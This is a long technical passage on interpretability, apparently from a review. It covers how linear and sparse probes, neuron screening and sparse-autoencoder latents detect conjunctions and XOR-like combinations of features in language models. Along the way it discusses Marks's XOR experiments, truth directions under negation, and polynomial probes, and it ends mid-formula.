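Gurnee and colleagues gave "living female soccer player" as an example of a conjunction. In their separate datasets, half the people are living, half are female, and a fifth of the athletes play soccer. If one dataset combined these rates and the attributes were independent, 5 percent of the people would be living female soccer players. The signal formulas would then give an ideal neuron for "soccer player" a mean difference of 0.84, and ideal neurons for "living" and "female" 0.53 each. With 6,000 passages there would be 300 positives, and an irrelevant neuron that is active half the time would typically reach about 0.03 by chance, so none of the three parts would be hard to detect.

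The best single neuron is the one for soccer. The F1 scores with one, two and three neurons are 0.4, 0.67 and 1, the same as for the eight people in the table.

Screening can fail in a real layer if several neurons track the same feature. Suppose three neurons all track soccer, each with a mean difference of 0.84. A researcher who keeps the top three neurons then captures only soccer, and the F1 score stays at 0.4, even though the neurons for "living" and "female" also carry signal. Keeping more neurons solves the problem. Adaptive thresholding should too, because a probe with an L2 penalty divides one weight among the duplicates. Each copy then tends to rank below "living" and "female", so the surplus copies drop out first. Either fix works only if the parts are in the same layer. Gurnee and colleagues say that models almost certainly combine features across layers as well, but they leave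 that case aside.

Neurons that represent different things can produce the same jump from a weak 1-sparse probe to a strong 3-sparse one. Suppose one model has an ideal neuron for each of the three attributes in the table of eight people, so that the eight possible patterns of activity occur once each. In another model, "living female soccer player" is a single feature in superposition across three neurons. Each of these neurons is also active on several unrelated kinds of text, which happen to produce the other seven patterns equally often. The probe receives only activations and labels, which are the same in both cases, so it will learn the same weights and get the same F1 scores.

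The two cases differ in why the neurons are active on negative examples. In the composed case, the first neuron is active on a living male singer, whereas in the superposed case it might be active on a recipe. Near misses, such as those in the compound-word dataset, make the probe's task harder, but they also let a researcher distinguish the two cases by testing each neuron on them. A neuron for "security" would be active on "airport security", but the "social security" neurons mostly were not.

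A result that is easy to interpret can still mislead. One neuron detected the titles of research papers with an F1 score above 0.95, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activity. Most of the rest came from section headings, which were too rare among the randomly chosen negative examples to lower the score.

### A good ranking and a good probe

Researchers usually judge a ranking of neurons by training a probe on the top of the list and reporting its accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, showed that this accuracy depends on the quality of the probe as well as the quality of the ranking. They studied multilingual BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, and counted each of the 768 coordinates of a layer's output as a neuron. Their probes predicted grammatical attributes such as number and gender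 in nine languages from three layers, for a total of 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer.

They compared three ways of ranking neurons. The first used the absolute weights of a linear probe. The second fitted normal distributions to the activations and repeatedly added the neuron that helped most given those already chosen. The third used the difference in mean activation between an attribute's values, summed over pairs when there were more than two values. They then tested each ranking, its reverse, and a random order with both a linear classifier and a Gaussian one.

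In almost half of the 156 cases, every ranking beat the random order and the random order beat every reversed ranking, as expected. In the others, one classifier with a random or reversed ranking could beat the other classifier with its own best ranking. The Gaussian classifier sometimes won because it memorised which words had which label and sometimes failed because the activations were far from normally distributed, and neither reason has to do with which neurons carry the information.

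The confusion is worse for a parity. A ranking that put both parts of a balanced XOR at the top would be ideal, but it would look worthless if judged by logistic regression on those two neurons, which would do no better than chance. Gurnee and colleagues avoid part of the problem by retraining the same kind of logistic regression after every selection method. This makes their comparison of methods fair for linear probes, but a method still gets no credit for finding parts that only a nonlinear classifier could use.

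Antverg and Belinkov also provide one of the best arguments for the mean difference. They modified the top-ranked neurons and measured the effect on the model's predictions for the attribute in question. By this measure, the mean difference was better than the other two rankings at finding neurons that the model used, though it did not excel at selecting neurons for a probe. It was also the most consistent across languages. For grammatical number, its top 100 neurons in Spanish and in French had 70 in common, compared with 13 expected by chance. Because the attributes were all simple ones, these results are evidence that screening finds units a model uses, but they don't show whether it finds the parts of a combination.

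### Screening the latents of sparse autoencoders

Screening is still common practice, now often with latents in place of neurons. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes work better on latents than on raw activations. They assembled 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one sentence follows from another, and whether an athlete plays basketball. They ran their main tests on Google's open model Gemma-2-9B and repeated the core ones on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

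For each dataset, they passed the activations at the last token through a sparse autoencoder with between about 16,000 and one million latents, and kept the 16 or 128 latents with the largest absolute mean difference. They trained a logistic regression with an L1 penalty on those latents and compared it with five methods applied to the raw activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. They measured each probe's AUC, the chance that it gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one.

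To avoid choosing the best method after seeing the test results, the researchers simulated a practitioner who tries every available method and keeps the one that does best on validation data. They compared this practitioner's test results with and without latents among the options. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner who had latents available chose them on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test result got slightly worse. The researchers then made the task harder by cutting the training data to as few as two examples, varying the share of positives from 5 to 95 percent, and flipping up to half of the labels. Latents did not meaningfully improve the average result in any of these settings. On eight datasets where the test text differed from the training text, for instance in its language, probes on latents often generalised worse than logistic regression on the raw activations.

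This is a poor result for latents as they stand, but its implications for screening are less clear. The experiment changed the coordinates to latents and also discarded nearly all of the latents. Probes on 128 latents did better than probes on 16, so at least some of the discarded latents carried signal. Comparing many latents with few cannot show how much of the signal was lost by discarding latents and how much the autoencoder failed to capture.

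The evidence for readability is somewhat stronger. One of the tasks was to detect the phrase "living room", which is also among the compound words of Gurnee and colleagues. Among the eight latents with the largest mean difference, Kantamneni and colleagues found one whose automatically written description was "mentions of living rooms", and another about objects and materials in scientific experiments. A language model ranked the eight by how relevant their descriptions were. A probe on the top-ranked latent alone had an AUC 0.024 higher on the shifted test data than a probe on all eight. So screening found a latent for a two-word combination, and a readable description helped to remove the irrelevant latents.

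Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, screened by mutual information instead. Their paper is mainly about how a few extremely large activations distort evaluations of autoencoders, and probing is a side test. They used four text classification datasets, covering sentiment in film reviews, sentiment in Amazon reviews, the topic of news stories, and emotion in short messages. For eight models, they averaged each latent's activation over up to 64 tokens, kept the latents whose firing had the most mutual information with the label, and trained a logistic regression on them. They repeated the selection inside each cross-validation fold so that examples held out to tune the probe could not influence which latents were chosen. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the four datasets, for half of the models.

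| Model | 1 latent | 20 latents | 100 latents | 20 random latents | All raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 59.1 | 75.1 | 79.0 | 47.8 | 80.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.2 | 79.4 | 83.3 | 45.5 | 86.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 58.2 | 78.9 | 82.0 | 46.7 | 86.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62.7 | 79.8 | 83.9 | 47.1 | 86.4 |

Twenty screened latents perform far better than twenty random ones. Across all eight models, 100 latents come within one to four points of a probe on the full residual stream. That loss is reasonable for someone who wants a list short enough to read. But the list is specific to one autoencoder. When Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders on the same model from different random starts, only 44 to 68 percent of latents had a close match in another run.

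### Could either study have found a parity?

Screening single units generally fails to find concepts whose parts carry little signal alone. Selection by mean difference misses the parts of a balanced parity. Mutual information does no better here, because Delisle and Tan computed it from whether a latent fires, and for a binary variable it is zero exactly when the two classes have equal firing rates. Even if both parts had been selected, the final logistic regression could not have combined them to detect the parity.

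Screening could still work in two cases. The autoencoder might have a latent for the combination itself, as it did for "living room", and then screening with either score would find it. Or the data might be unbalanced, so that the parts keep some signal. Neither paper was designed to test concepts whose parts carry little signal alone. Kantamneni and colleagues had originally collected their datasets for other purposes. Their decision trees and neural networks could in principle have learned a parity from raw activations, so on a suitable dataset the latents would have done much worse, in large part because of the screening step.

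Ordinary tasks may also contain hidden parities. Suppose every sentence in a set of reviews has either one positive or one negative word, equally often, and a tenth of the sentences also have a "not" that reverses the meaning. A sentence is then positive when it contains either a positive word or "not", but not both. As in the earlier XOR with one rare and one balanced part, screening would keep "positive word" and drop "not". The probe would then be right on 90 percent of sentences but wrong on every negated one. Delisle and Tan report accuracies between 78 and 91 percent on film reviews for probes with 20 latents, but these figures can't show whether a probe handles negation. If the model has already computed the sentiment of the whole sentence, a single latent may carry it and the problem disappears. Checking this requires testing the probe on negated sentences.

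### When a part goes silent

All the calculations so far assume that a part's unit stays active when the other parts are present. This is doubtful for latents, and *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes one way it fails, called absorption. An autoencoder may have a general latent for words that begin with L and a specific latent for one of those words. Because training penalises having many latents active, the specific latent can come to represent the first letter as well, and the general latent then stays inactive on that word. Absorption is related to feature splitting, in which a concept that has one latent in a small autoencoder has several in a larger one.

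The study uses *k*-sparse probes to detect splitting. If the F1 score jumps when the probe may use one more latent, the concept has probably split. In one autoencoder, adding a second latent sharply improved the probe for the letter L but hardly changed the one for N. Absorption was more common in autoencoders with more latents and in those with fewer active at once. People often want both properties because they are supposed to make latents more specific and easier to read.

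Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, studied how latents represent combinations. If latents stand for separate properties, the latents active on "yellow shovel" should be roughly those for "shovel" plus those for "yellow". They first used a toy model to check that autoencoders can behave this way. They generated activations in 50 dimensions by adding up known directions, as many as 100, each present with a probability of 0.2. They then trained an autoencoder on these activations and compared the latents active on a pair of features with the union of the latents active on each feature alone. The measures of overlap were mostly between 0.8 and 1. When a small autoencoder had too few latents for ten features, its errors were mainly missing latents rather than unexpected ones. In 1,000 dimensions with up to 5,000 features, the match was again good once the autoencoder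 was wide enough.

Real language models behaved differently. The researchers wrote 200 sequences of phrases, each starting with a noun and adding up to five compatible adjectives in front of it. They placed every phrase in the same short sentence and recorded which latents were active on the noun. Typically, 20 to 60 percent of the latents active on the bare noun became inactive when adjectives came before it. The share grew with the number of adjectives and often with the depth of the layer. The trends were similar in models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

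Absorption alone does not seem to explain this. The Matryoshka autoencoders lost latents in much the same way as the other types, even though their training reduces absorption. It forces a small first group of latents to reconstruct the activations by itself, which keeps general latents in use. The information had not always vanished from the model either. In the middle layers, about 60 percent of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer. On the noun itself, most of these had an input close to zero where they went missing, which suggests that they faded rather than being actively suppressed. Certain designs also make some loss unavoidable, because an autoencoder that always keeps the same number of latents active has to drop one for each one it adds.

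Suppose a part's latent fails to fire on a share *a* of the positives but fires normally on the negatives. Its average on the positives falls from 1 to 1 − *a*, so its mean difference falls by *a*. For a conjunction of three fair parts, the mean difference drops from 0.57 to 0.37 when *a* is 0.2, and to about zero when *a* is 0.57. A single-unit score can then fail to distinguish the conjunction from a parity, even though the parts themselves carry plenty of signal. Rare parts are much less vulnerable because their mean difference starts higher. If yellow things and shovels each appear in 1 percent of the texts, independently, the mean difference for either latent starts at 0.99 and is still 0.39 when the latent fails to fire on 60 percent of yellow shovels.

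Bolik and colleagues measured the share of a noun's latents that go silent, which only approximates *a* because *a* concerns how often one particular latent goes silent. The latents that matter most for "shovel" may be more stable than the rest. Automatic descriptions predicted the activity of the latents that went silent slightly less well, which is weak evidence for this.

Complete absorption can even help screening. If a latent for yellow shovels takes over entirely from the general latents for "yellow" and "shovel", the general latents don't activate on any positive example, but the new latent activates on all of them and on nothing else. Its mean difference is 1, so screening against the label "yellow shovel" will rank it first. This works because screening scores latents on examples of the combination itself. Someone who instead picks the "yellow" and "shovel" latents from separate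 datasets, expecting both to activate on a yellow shovel, will find that neither does.

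## The case for a linear probe on the whole layer

Screening finds "yellow shovel" when one latent stands for the whole phrase. A model could instead represent the phrase as a direction across thousands of units, each carrying a small share of the signal. No unit would then score well alone, and keeping only the best 16 or 100 would discard most of the signal. The obvious remedy is to train a linear probe on all the layer's units instead of selecting a few.

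Probing the whole layer helps even with concepts that screening works fairly well for. A full probe keeps units that only cancel noise, like the sport neuron in the earlier example, and in Delisle and Tan's tests it beat even 100 screened latents. XOR is harder, because a weighted sum of two balanced parts is right at most 75 percent of the time. But a layer's activations come from many nonlinear steps, and if one of those steps has already combined the parts, a linear probe may be able to read the result directly.

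### A third direction for XOR

Suppose the layer has one direction for each of two attributes. The four combinations of present and absent are then the corners of a square. A linear probe divides these corners with a straight line, which is enough for 14 of the 16 possible yes-or-no rules over the two attributes. The exceptions are XOR (exactly one is present) and its opposite (both or neither).

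Now give the layer a third direction, perpendicular to the other two, for *c* = *a* XOR *b*.

| *a* | *b* | *c* | AND: (*a* + *b* − *c*)/2 | OR: (*a* + *b* + *c*)/2 | *a* but not *b*: (*a* − *b* + *c*)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The four points no longer lie in one plane, so a weighted sum plus a constant can produce any four outputs, and every Boolean rule over the two attributes becomes linearly decodable. In the Fourier expansion, the parts supply the terms *x*₁ and *x*₂, and the third direction supplies the missing product *x*₁*x*₂. A third direction for AND would work equally well.

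A layer needs 2ⁿ − 1 directions to make every rule over *n* attributes decodable, which is 7 for three attributes and 1,023 for ten. Covering only the pairs takes fewer directions, but 1,000 attributes still have 499,500 pairs. The residual stream of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, has 5,120 dimensions, so a model of that size could hold that many XORs only in superposition. It seems odd that training would use capacity on them.

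### Marks's experiments

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind suggested that a language model with linear directions for two features will often also have one for their XOR, even when the XOR has no obvious use to the model. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, found this very hard to believe and ran experiments in January 2024 that he expected to refute it, but the results changed his mind.

He started from about 1,500 statements of the form "The city of Paris is in France" and a matching set with "not" inserted. He put "Alice:" in front of half the statements and their negations, and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Each text has three yes-or-no attributes: whether it starts with "Alice", whether it contains "not", and whether it is true. He ran the texts through LLaMA-2-13B and recorded the residual stream at layer 14 on the final full stop. He then trained linear probes on 80 percent of the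 examples and tested them on the other 20 percent.

The probes for XORs were perfect or nearly perfect. "Alice" XOR "not" matters most here because it's hard to think of any reason for a model to compute it. The XOR of "not" and "true" is less surprising. It holds for true statements without "not" and false statements with it, which are the statements whose city is in the country they name. A model that looks up where the city is will have this feature anyway.

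Marks then subtracted the average activation of the negated statements from each negated statement's activation, and did the same for the affirmative ones. This gave the two groups the same average along every direction, so a linear probe could no longer detect "not" well. Probes could still decode "Alice" XOR "not" and "not" XOR "true", so they must have been using something other than the direction for "not" itself.

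He got the same result when he moved the names to the end of the text and read the activations there. The result also held for text that the model generated at random, followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed". A probe could detect whether exactly one of "true" and "banana" was present.

The XOR directions in the real model depend on training, rather than arising by chance as they might in any large enough network of nonlinear functions. Marks tested this by shuffling the weights within each of the model's parameter matrices, which destroys what the model has learned but keeps the weights' overall statistics. Probes could still decode "Alice" and "not", as expected, because a given token always enters the network in the same way. But the probe for their XOR failed to beat the 75 percent accuracy that a detector for OR would reach. None of these experiments removed an XOR direction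 to see whether the model's behaviour changed, so they don't show whether the model uses it.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Another researcher tried a similar test on an unpublished internal model, using 100,000 Amazon reviews instead of the city statements. Probes for "Alice" and for positive sentiment each exceeded 90 percent accuracy, but the probe for their XOR reached 75 percent at best, depending on the layer. A probe can reach 75 percent using the two parts alone, so this result is no evidence of an XOR direction. The researcher reported it with low confidence. In a separate test on Pythia-70M, the XOR probe beat 75 percent only at the last layer and at one point in training, after 16,000 steps.

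Some of Marks's probes on the shuffled network scored well below 50 percent, although a useless probe should be right about half the time. This is probably because his training and test sets were not independent. In a small balanced dataset, every chance pattern in the training set reverses in the test set. Suppose ten statements mention India, five true and five false, and the training set happens to get all five true ones and three of the false ones. A probe may learn that "India" suggests truth, but the two statements left for testing are both false.

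This flaw lowers scores, so it can't explain near-perfect ones. Overlap between a statement and its negation can't explain them either. The two have the same speaker, so "Alice" XOR "not" is true of one and false of the other, and a probe that had memorised the city would get the second one wrong. The small sample also matters because a linear probe with about 2,400 training examples in 5,120 dimensions can fit almost any labelling of its training set, so only test accuracy is useful evidence. Marks later ran 10,000 examples of a new kind of text, and the scores far below 50 percent disappeared. But in that run the model represented one of the two words poorly at the position he probed, so it is a weak test of XOR.

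The evidence for *arbitrary* XORs is therefore very limited. It covers a handful of feature pairs, mostly about whether particular words are present, and the clear positive results come from one trained model.

### Why a model might represent XORs

Shah thought XORs of features could be useful. A model may need to combine other features with "not" to handle negation, and people can't easily judge which features help predict the next token. Another suggestion is that early layers compute many combinations before the model has enough context to determine which ones matter, and later layers select the ones they need. Marks replied that "Alice" XOR "not" was probably useless on every training text, so the model would have had to learn to combine features in general. It would also need some way to stop before it combined the combinations.

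XORs could also be a by-product of interference. Suppose that attribute *a* alone adds a vector **u** to the activations and *b* alone adds **v**, but together they add **u** + **v** + **d**. The extra vector **d** could come from an attention head that carries both attributes. Such a head has a fixed amount of attention to divide among tokens, so it may carry less of one attribute when the other is present. The activations are then

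*a***u** + *b***v** + *ab***d** = *a*(**u** + **d**/2) + *b*(**v** + **d**/2) − *c***d**/2,

because *ab* = (*a* + *b* − *c*)/2. As long as **d** is not just a mixture of **u** and **v**, it gives the layer an XOR direction, half as long as **d** itself. If the interference is slight, the direction will be short. This fits what Marks saw when he sorted the directions in his data by how much the activations varied along them. "Not" showed up in the first and "Alice" in the third, but their XOR became visible only from about the sixth. On this account a model should need no special reason to produce XORs, so small models should show traces of them too, and the Pythia result is weak evidence against that.

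Marks leaned towards a different explanation, in which the probe adds up many features that are each slightly related to the combination. Representing "Michael Jordan" separately from "Michael" and "Jordan" is useful to a model, and a probe could use that feature to build the XOR of the two names. "Alice" and "not" have no such feature, but thousands of features might differ a little when both words are present. If 1,000 features each shift by a tenth of a standard deviation and their noise is independent, their sum separates the two classes with about 94 percent accuracy. Reaching 99.5 percent would take about 2,650 features. Marks doubted that so many suitable features exist for a random pair of words, and a probe would also have to learn the right weights from only 2,400 examples.

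The shuffled network is evidence against pure chance, but it can't distinguish between these three explanations, because shuffling destroys useful computation, systematic interference and meaningful features alike. An informal simulation by another researcher points towards the last two. In it, random ten-layer networks produced readable XORs when the input repeated each feature many times, but not when each feature appeared only once. Trained transformers do represent features redundantly, though perhaps not as much as the simulation required.

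### Many combinations from few neurons

Theoretical work helps explain how a layer could hold so many combinations. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) studied a task they call universal AND. The input has *m* yes-or-no features, with at most a fixed number *s* present at once, and the layer must make the AND of every pair linearly decodable. Using one neuron per pair would work, but that takes 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features.

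Their construction instead shares neurons among pairs of features. Each neuron takes input from a small random subset of the features and becomes active when at least two of them are present. A probe computes the AND of a pair by averaging all the neurons that take input from both features. Other active features can also activate some of those neurons, but this is rare because few features are present at once, and averaging shrinks the effect. For an error of at most ε, the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of log *m*, divided by ε². If the input features are in superposition, it grows roughly as √*m*/ε².

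These statements are about growth and guarantee little at ordinary sizes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, gives the logarithm's exponent as eight. With natural logarithms and a constant of 1, that comes to about 5 million neurons for 1,000 features, ten times as many as the simple solution needs.

If every pair of features has a direction for its AND, every pair also has one for its XOR. The XOR readout is the sum of the two features' readouts minus twice the readout for their AND. *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, an informal first version of the same work, makes this point in direct reply to Marks.

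Hänni and colleagues also proved that every pairwise AND is decodable from a wide enough layer with random, normally distributed weights, even without training. The probe adds the activations of the neurons whose weights on the two features have the same sign and subtracts the activations of those whose weights have opposite signs. When only one of the features is present, the two groups are equally active on average and cancel out. When only those two features are present, the average activation is 0.80 for same-sign neurons and 0.33 for opposite-sign neurons (for weights with a standard deviation of 1), so a difference remains.

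The XOR may not have been decodable in the shuffled network because the theorem's assumptions don't hold there. The theorem assumes that both features reach the neurons at full strength and that few other features are active. In a shuffled transformer, the name "Alice" reaches the final full stop only through scrambled attention, and probably faintly. The combined trace of two faint signals would be fainter still, and a probe with 2,400 examples could easily miss it.

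Hänni and colleagues conclude that a probe may detect concepts that the model never uses, and they suggest this as an explanation of Marks's results. They also distinguish weak from strong representation. A layer weakly represents a feature if some flat boundary separates the positive examples from the negative ones. It strongly represents the feature if some weighted sum of the activations is within ε of 1 on every positive example and within ε of 0 on every negative one. A probe's accuracy is evidence only of weak representation. Later layers can build on strongly represented features, but when features are weakly represented, the gap between the classes may be so small that a further MLP layer cannot compute even the AND of two of them.

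A network also needs fewer neurons to make combinations readable by a probe than to write them out for later layers. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) proves lower bounds on the size of a network whose inputs, neurons and outputs are all in superposition. For pairwise ANDs, the number of neurons needed grows roughly as the square root of the number of outputs, while merely storing features can take as few as the logarithm of the number of features. For a million features, that is about 1,000 neurons compared with about 14, ignoring constants and smaller factors. This is a reason to expect a trained model to write out only selected combinations for later layers.

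### A network that learned universal AND

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained small networks on universal AND, typically with 100 inputs, three of them active at a time, and 1,000 neurons for the 4,950 pairs. The networks learned a different solution from the theoretical constructions, in which most weights are zero. Every neuron had a nonzero weight on every input, roughly 0.1 for about three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest.

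For any two inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups. The table shows each group's output, ignoring interference from other inputs and assuming a bias of 0.05, along with the weights that a linear readout needs.

| Weights on the two inputs | Output: neither active | Only the first | Only the second | Both | Readout weight for the first input | For AND | For XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
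| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.1 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 | −4 | 6.7 |
| −0.25 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | −4 | −4 | 6.7 |
| −0.25 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.7 | 4 | −13.3 |

A linear probe can read XOR from the layer, although nobody trained the network to compute it. Reading XOR takes larger weights than reading a single input. The squares of the four weights add up to about 267 for XOR and about 46 for a single input. Under the usual L2 penalty, a probe that could fit its labels with either direction will therefore mostly use the single input. Newgas notes that an L1 penalty can reverse this for some mixes of weights.

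The solution also depends on sparsity. When ten or more of the 100 inputs were active, the networks began to learn cruder approximations, such as 0.4 times the sum of the two inputs, particularly when they had few neurons. Such a readout contains no information about XOR beyond what the parts provide. When Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout, the readout weights formed much the same pattern as before, which agrees with the theorem about random layers. These networks had one hidden layer and separate, unmixed inputs, so the results support the interference explanation in principle but don't show that LLaMA-2-13B works this way.

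### What XOR directions cost a probe

If models do have XOR directions, a probe for a simple attribute can become less reliable when another attribute changes. Suppose we train a probe for *a* on data in which *b* is always absent. On those data, *a* and *a* XOR *b* are identical, so the probe will use both directions. On data in which *b* is always present, *a* XOR *b* is the opposite of *a*, so the two directions have opposing effects on the probe's output.

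With the earlier coordinates and directions of equal length, the probe learns the score *a* + *c*. In training, this score is 0 for negatives and 2 for positives. When *b* is present, it is 1 for both, so the probe does no better than chance. Marks pointed out that the same failure would occur with any attribute that stays constant in training and changes afterwards, such as the text's topic. Linear probes would then rarely work on new kinds of data, but in practice they often do, and they get worse gradually as the data become less similar to the training data.

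Shah answered that the basic features are more salient than their XORs, meaning that the activations vary more along them. Suppose the direction for *a* has length α and the direction for the XOR, *c*, has length γ. If the noise is equal in all directions, the best probe weights each direction in proportion to its length, and the score becomes α²*a* + γ²*c*. The gap between positives and negatives is α² + γ² in training. When *b* changes, the midpoint stays the same but the gap shrinks to α² − γ², which is (α² − γ²)/(α² + γ²) of its training size.

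| Length of the XOR direction relative to that of *a* | Gap after *b* changes, as a share of the training gap | Accuracy after *b* changes, if it was 99% in training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 92% |
| 0.75 | 0.28 | 74% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | −0.60 | 8% |

An XOR direction half as long as the main one does modest damage, as Shah argued. He expected XORs to be less salient than basic features whether they are by-products or useful. By-products should weaken as more features enter the combination, and useful XORs are still less useful than basic features, so training should devote less capacity to them.

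Short directions can add up, though. Suppose 100 other attributes are constant in training, and each has an XOR direction with *a* that is a tenth as long as the direction for *a*. Their squared lengths sum to α², the squared length of the direction for *a*, so together they contribute as much to the score gap as *a* does. If half of these attributes change, the gap falls to half its training size, and if all of them change, it falls to zero. This would produce the gradual decline that researchers see. It also means that checking that each XOR has little effect on its own is not enough.

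Shah saw this as a familiar problem in which two features coincide in the training data and the probe picks up the wrong one. Marks agreed that one could describe it that way but thought it was harder to fix. A researcher can stop the XOR from predicting the label by balancing the dataset for a few suspicious attributes, but can't do this for every attribute the model represents.

Some methods deliberately remove the main direction, so its greater salience no longer protects the probe. Shah's original example came from contrast-consistent search, which looks for a truth direction without labels. It first subtracts averages so that the probe cannot simply detect the words "true" and "false", but this leaves XORs with those words in place. He predicted that a probe trained on "banana" texts after this step would almost always be wrong on "shed" texts, while an ordinary probe would do well.

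### Probes for truth and the word "not"

Marks found that a truth probe trained on Alice's statements did fine on Bob's, which fits the view that XORs with "Alice" are much less salient than truth. But a probe trained on affirmative statements did much worse on negated ones.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, examined that failure on six topics, including cities, chemical symbols and translations from Spanish. They approximated each activation vector as

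**μ** + τ**t**_G + τ*p***t**_P,

where **μ** is the average for the topic, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and *p* is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The product τ*p* is a parity, so **t**_P is an XOR direction in all but name. In layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, the general direction **t**_G separated true from false with an AUC of 0.98, whether or not the statements contained "not". The AUC along **t**_P was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones, which means that it ranked nearly all of the latter backwards. Training on affirmative statements alone produced a mixture of the two directions, just as the argument about constant attributes predicts.

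Bürger and colleagues found a similar pair of directions in several other models, including the chat version of LLaMA-2-13B. By training on both kinds of statement, they isolated **t**_G, which also worked on German statements and on statements joined by "and" or "or", though the training data contained neither. Here, varying the one attribute that mattered could make a full linear probe generalise, but the researchers had to know which attribute to vary.

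A probe's performance depends on the layer as well as the training data. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of four newer Llama and Gemma models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onward. On negated statements, their AUC was about 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, but probes in the middle layers generalised well.

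Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variation lay along each direction. At layer 7, **t**_P accounted for about 0.38 and **t**_G for about 0.1. If the directions are perpendicular, these shares are proportional to squared lengths, and the formula for the gap gives −0.58, a clear reversal. At layer 12, the depth at which Bürger and colleagues had probed LLaMA3-8B, both shares were about 0.33, and by the middle layers **t**_G dominated. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the pair of directions reflects a temporary stage in the model's processing.

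For statements about cities, τ*p* is 1 when the city is in the country named. A natural reading is that early layers look up this fact and later layers combine it with "not" to get the truth of the sentence. On that reading, the feature that generalises badly is the basic one, and truth is the XOR of that feature and negation. This is good evidence that models compute some XORs for a purpose and that such XORs can become highly salient. It is much weaker evidence for the claim about arbitrary XORs, since there is no comparable explanation for the XOR of "Alice" and "not".

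How well a probe transfers may also depend on how capable the model is. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes this and tests transfer from affirmative to negated statements in models from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-70B. It counts a probe as successful if its AUC is above 0.5. This threshold is low because a probe exceeds it whenever the XOR direction is even slightly shorter than the truth direction.

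Poulis and colleagues also tested statements whose truth depends on a count, for example that exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. A threshold on the sum of the five separate facts can't detect "exactly two", since it would have to accept two and reject both one and three. A linear probe could still detect whether such statements were true, but only in later layers, about as deep as for arithmetic. When the list had only two cities, "exactly two" was a simple conjunction, and the probe succeeded in early to middle layers. A linear probe on the whole layer can therefore detect a combination that no weighted sum of its parts would give, but only in a layer where the model has already combined them.

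## The case for building interactions into the detector

When a layer carries two attributes but not their XOR, a linear probe on that layer cannot detect the XOR reliably, no matter how many units it uses. A researcher can either probe a later layer, where the model may have combined the attributes, or let the detector combine them by giving it products of units as well as the units themselves.

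With the coding used for the Fourier expansion, where a part is −1 when true and +1 when false, one product is enough.

| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *x*₁*x*₂ | Exactly one true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | no |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | yes |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | yes |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | no |

When two units take the values −1 and +1, a detector can compute their XOR without error by checking whether *x*₁*x*₂ is negative, while a linear probe on the two units cannot exceed 75 percent accuracy on balanced data. Real units are often closer to 0 and 1, where the product gives AND instead of XOR. In that case the detector also needs the individual units, because XOR is their sum minus twice their product.

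Detecting a parity over *k* balanced, independent parts requires the product of all *k*. Shorter products are uncorrelated with the parity, so no weighted sum of them can match its sign on every example. Longer products are also less reliable. If each unit has the right sign 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, a product of two is right 82 percent of the time and a product of five only 66 percent.

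The residual stream of Google's Gemma 3 27B has 5,376 dimensions, which makes about 14.4 million products of two units and 26 billion products of three. A researcher could still score every pair the way screening scores single units, and chance correlations would not be much of a problem. With 6,000 examples and a balanced label, the best of 14.4 million irrelevant products would typically have a correlation of about 0.07 with the label, compared with about 0.64 for the right product, even if each of its units had the right sign only 90 percent of the time. Superposition is a bigger problem. If a model spreads each attribute over 100 units, 10,000 pairs share the signal and no pair stands out, so a practical detector has to multiply directions instead of individual units.

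### Truncated polynomial classifiers

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, built a detector of this kind to flag harmful requests to language models. Its score is a polynomial in the activations *z*:

*s* = *w*₀ + Σ *wᵢzᵢ* + Σ *wᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ* + Σ *wᵢⱼₖzᵢzⱼzₖ* + …

The constant and the first sum are an ordinary linear probe. The next sum covers pairs of units, the one after it covers triples, and the researchers went up to products of five. Since a separate weight for every product would be unmanageable, they replaced each sum of degree *k* with

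Σᵣ λᵣ (**z** · **u**ᵣ)ᵏ,

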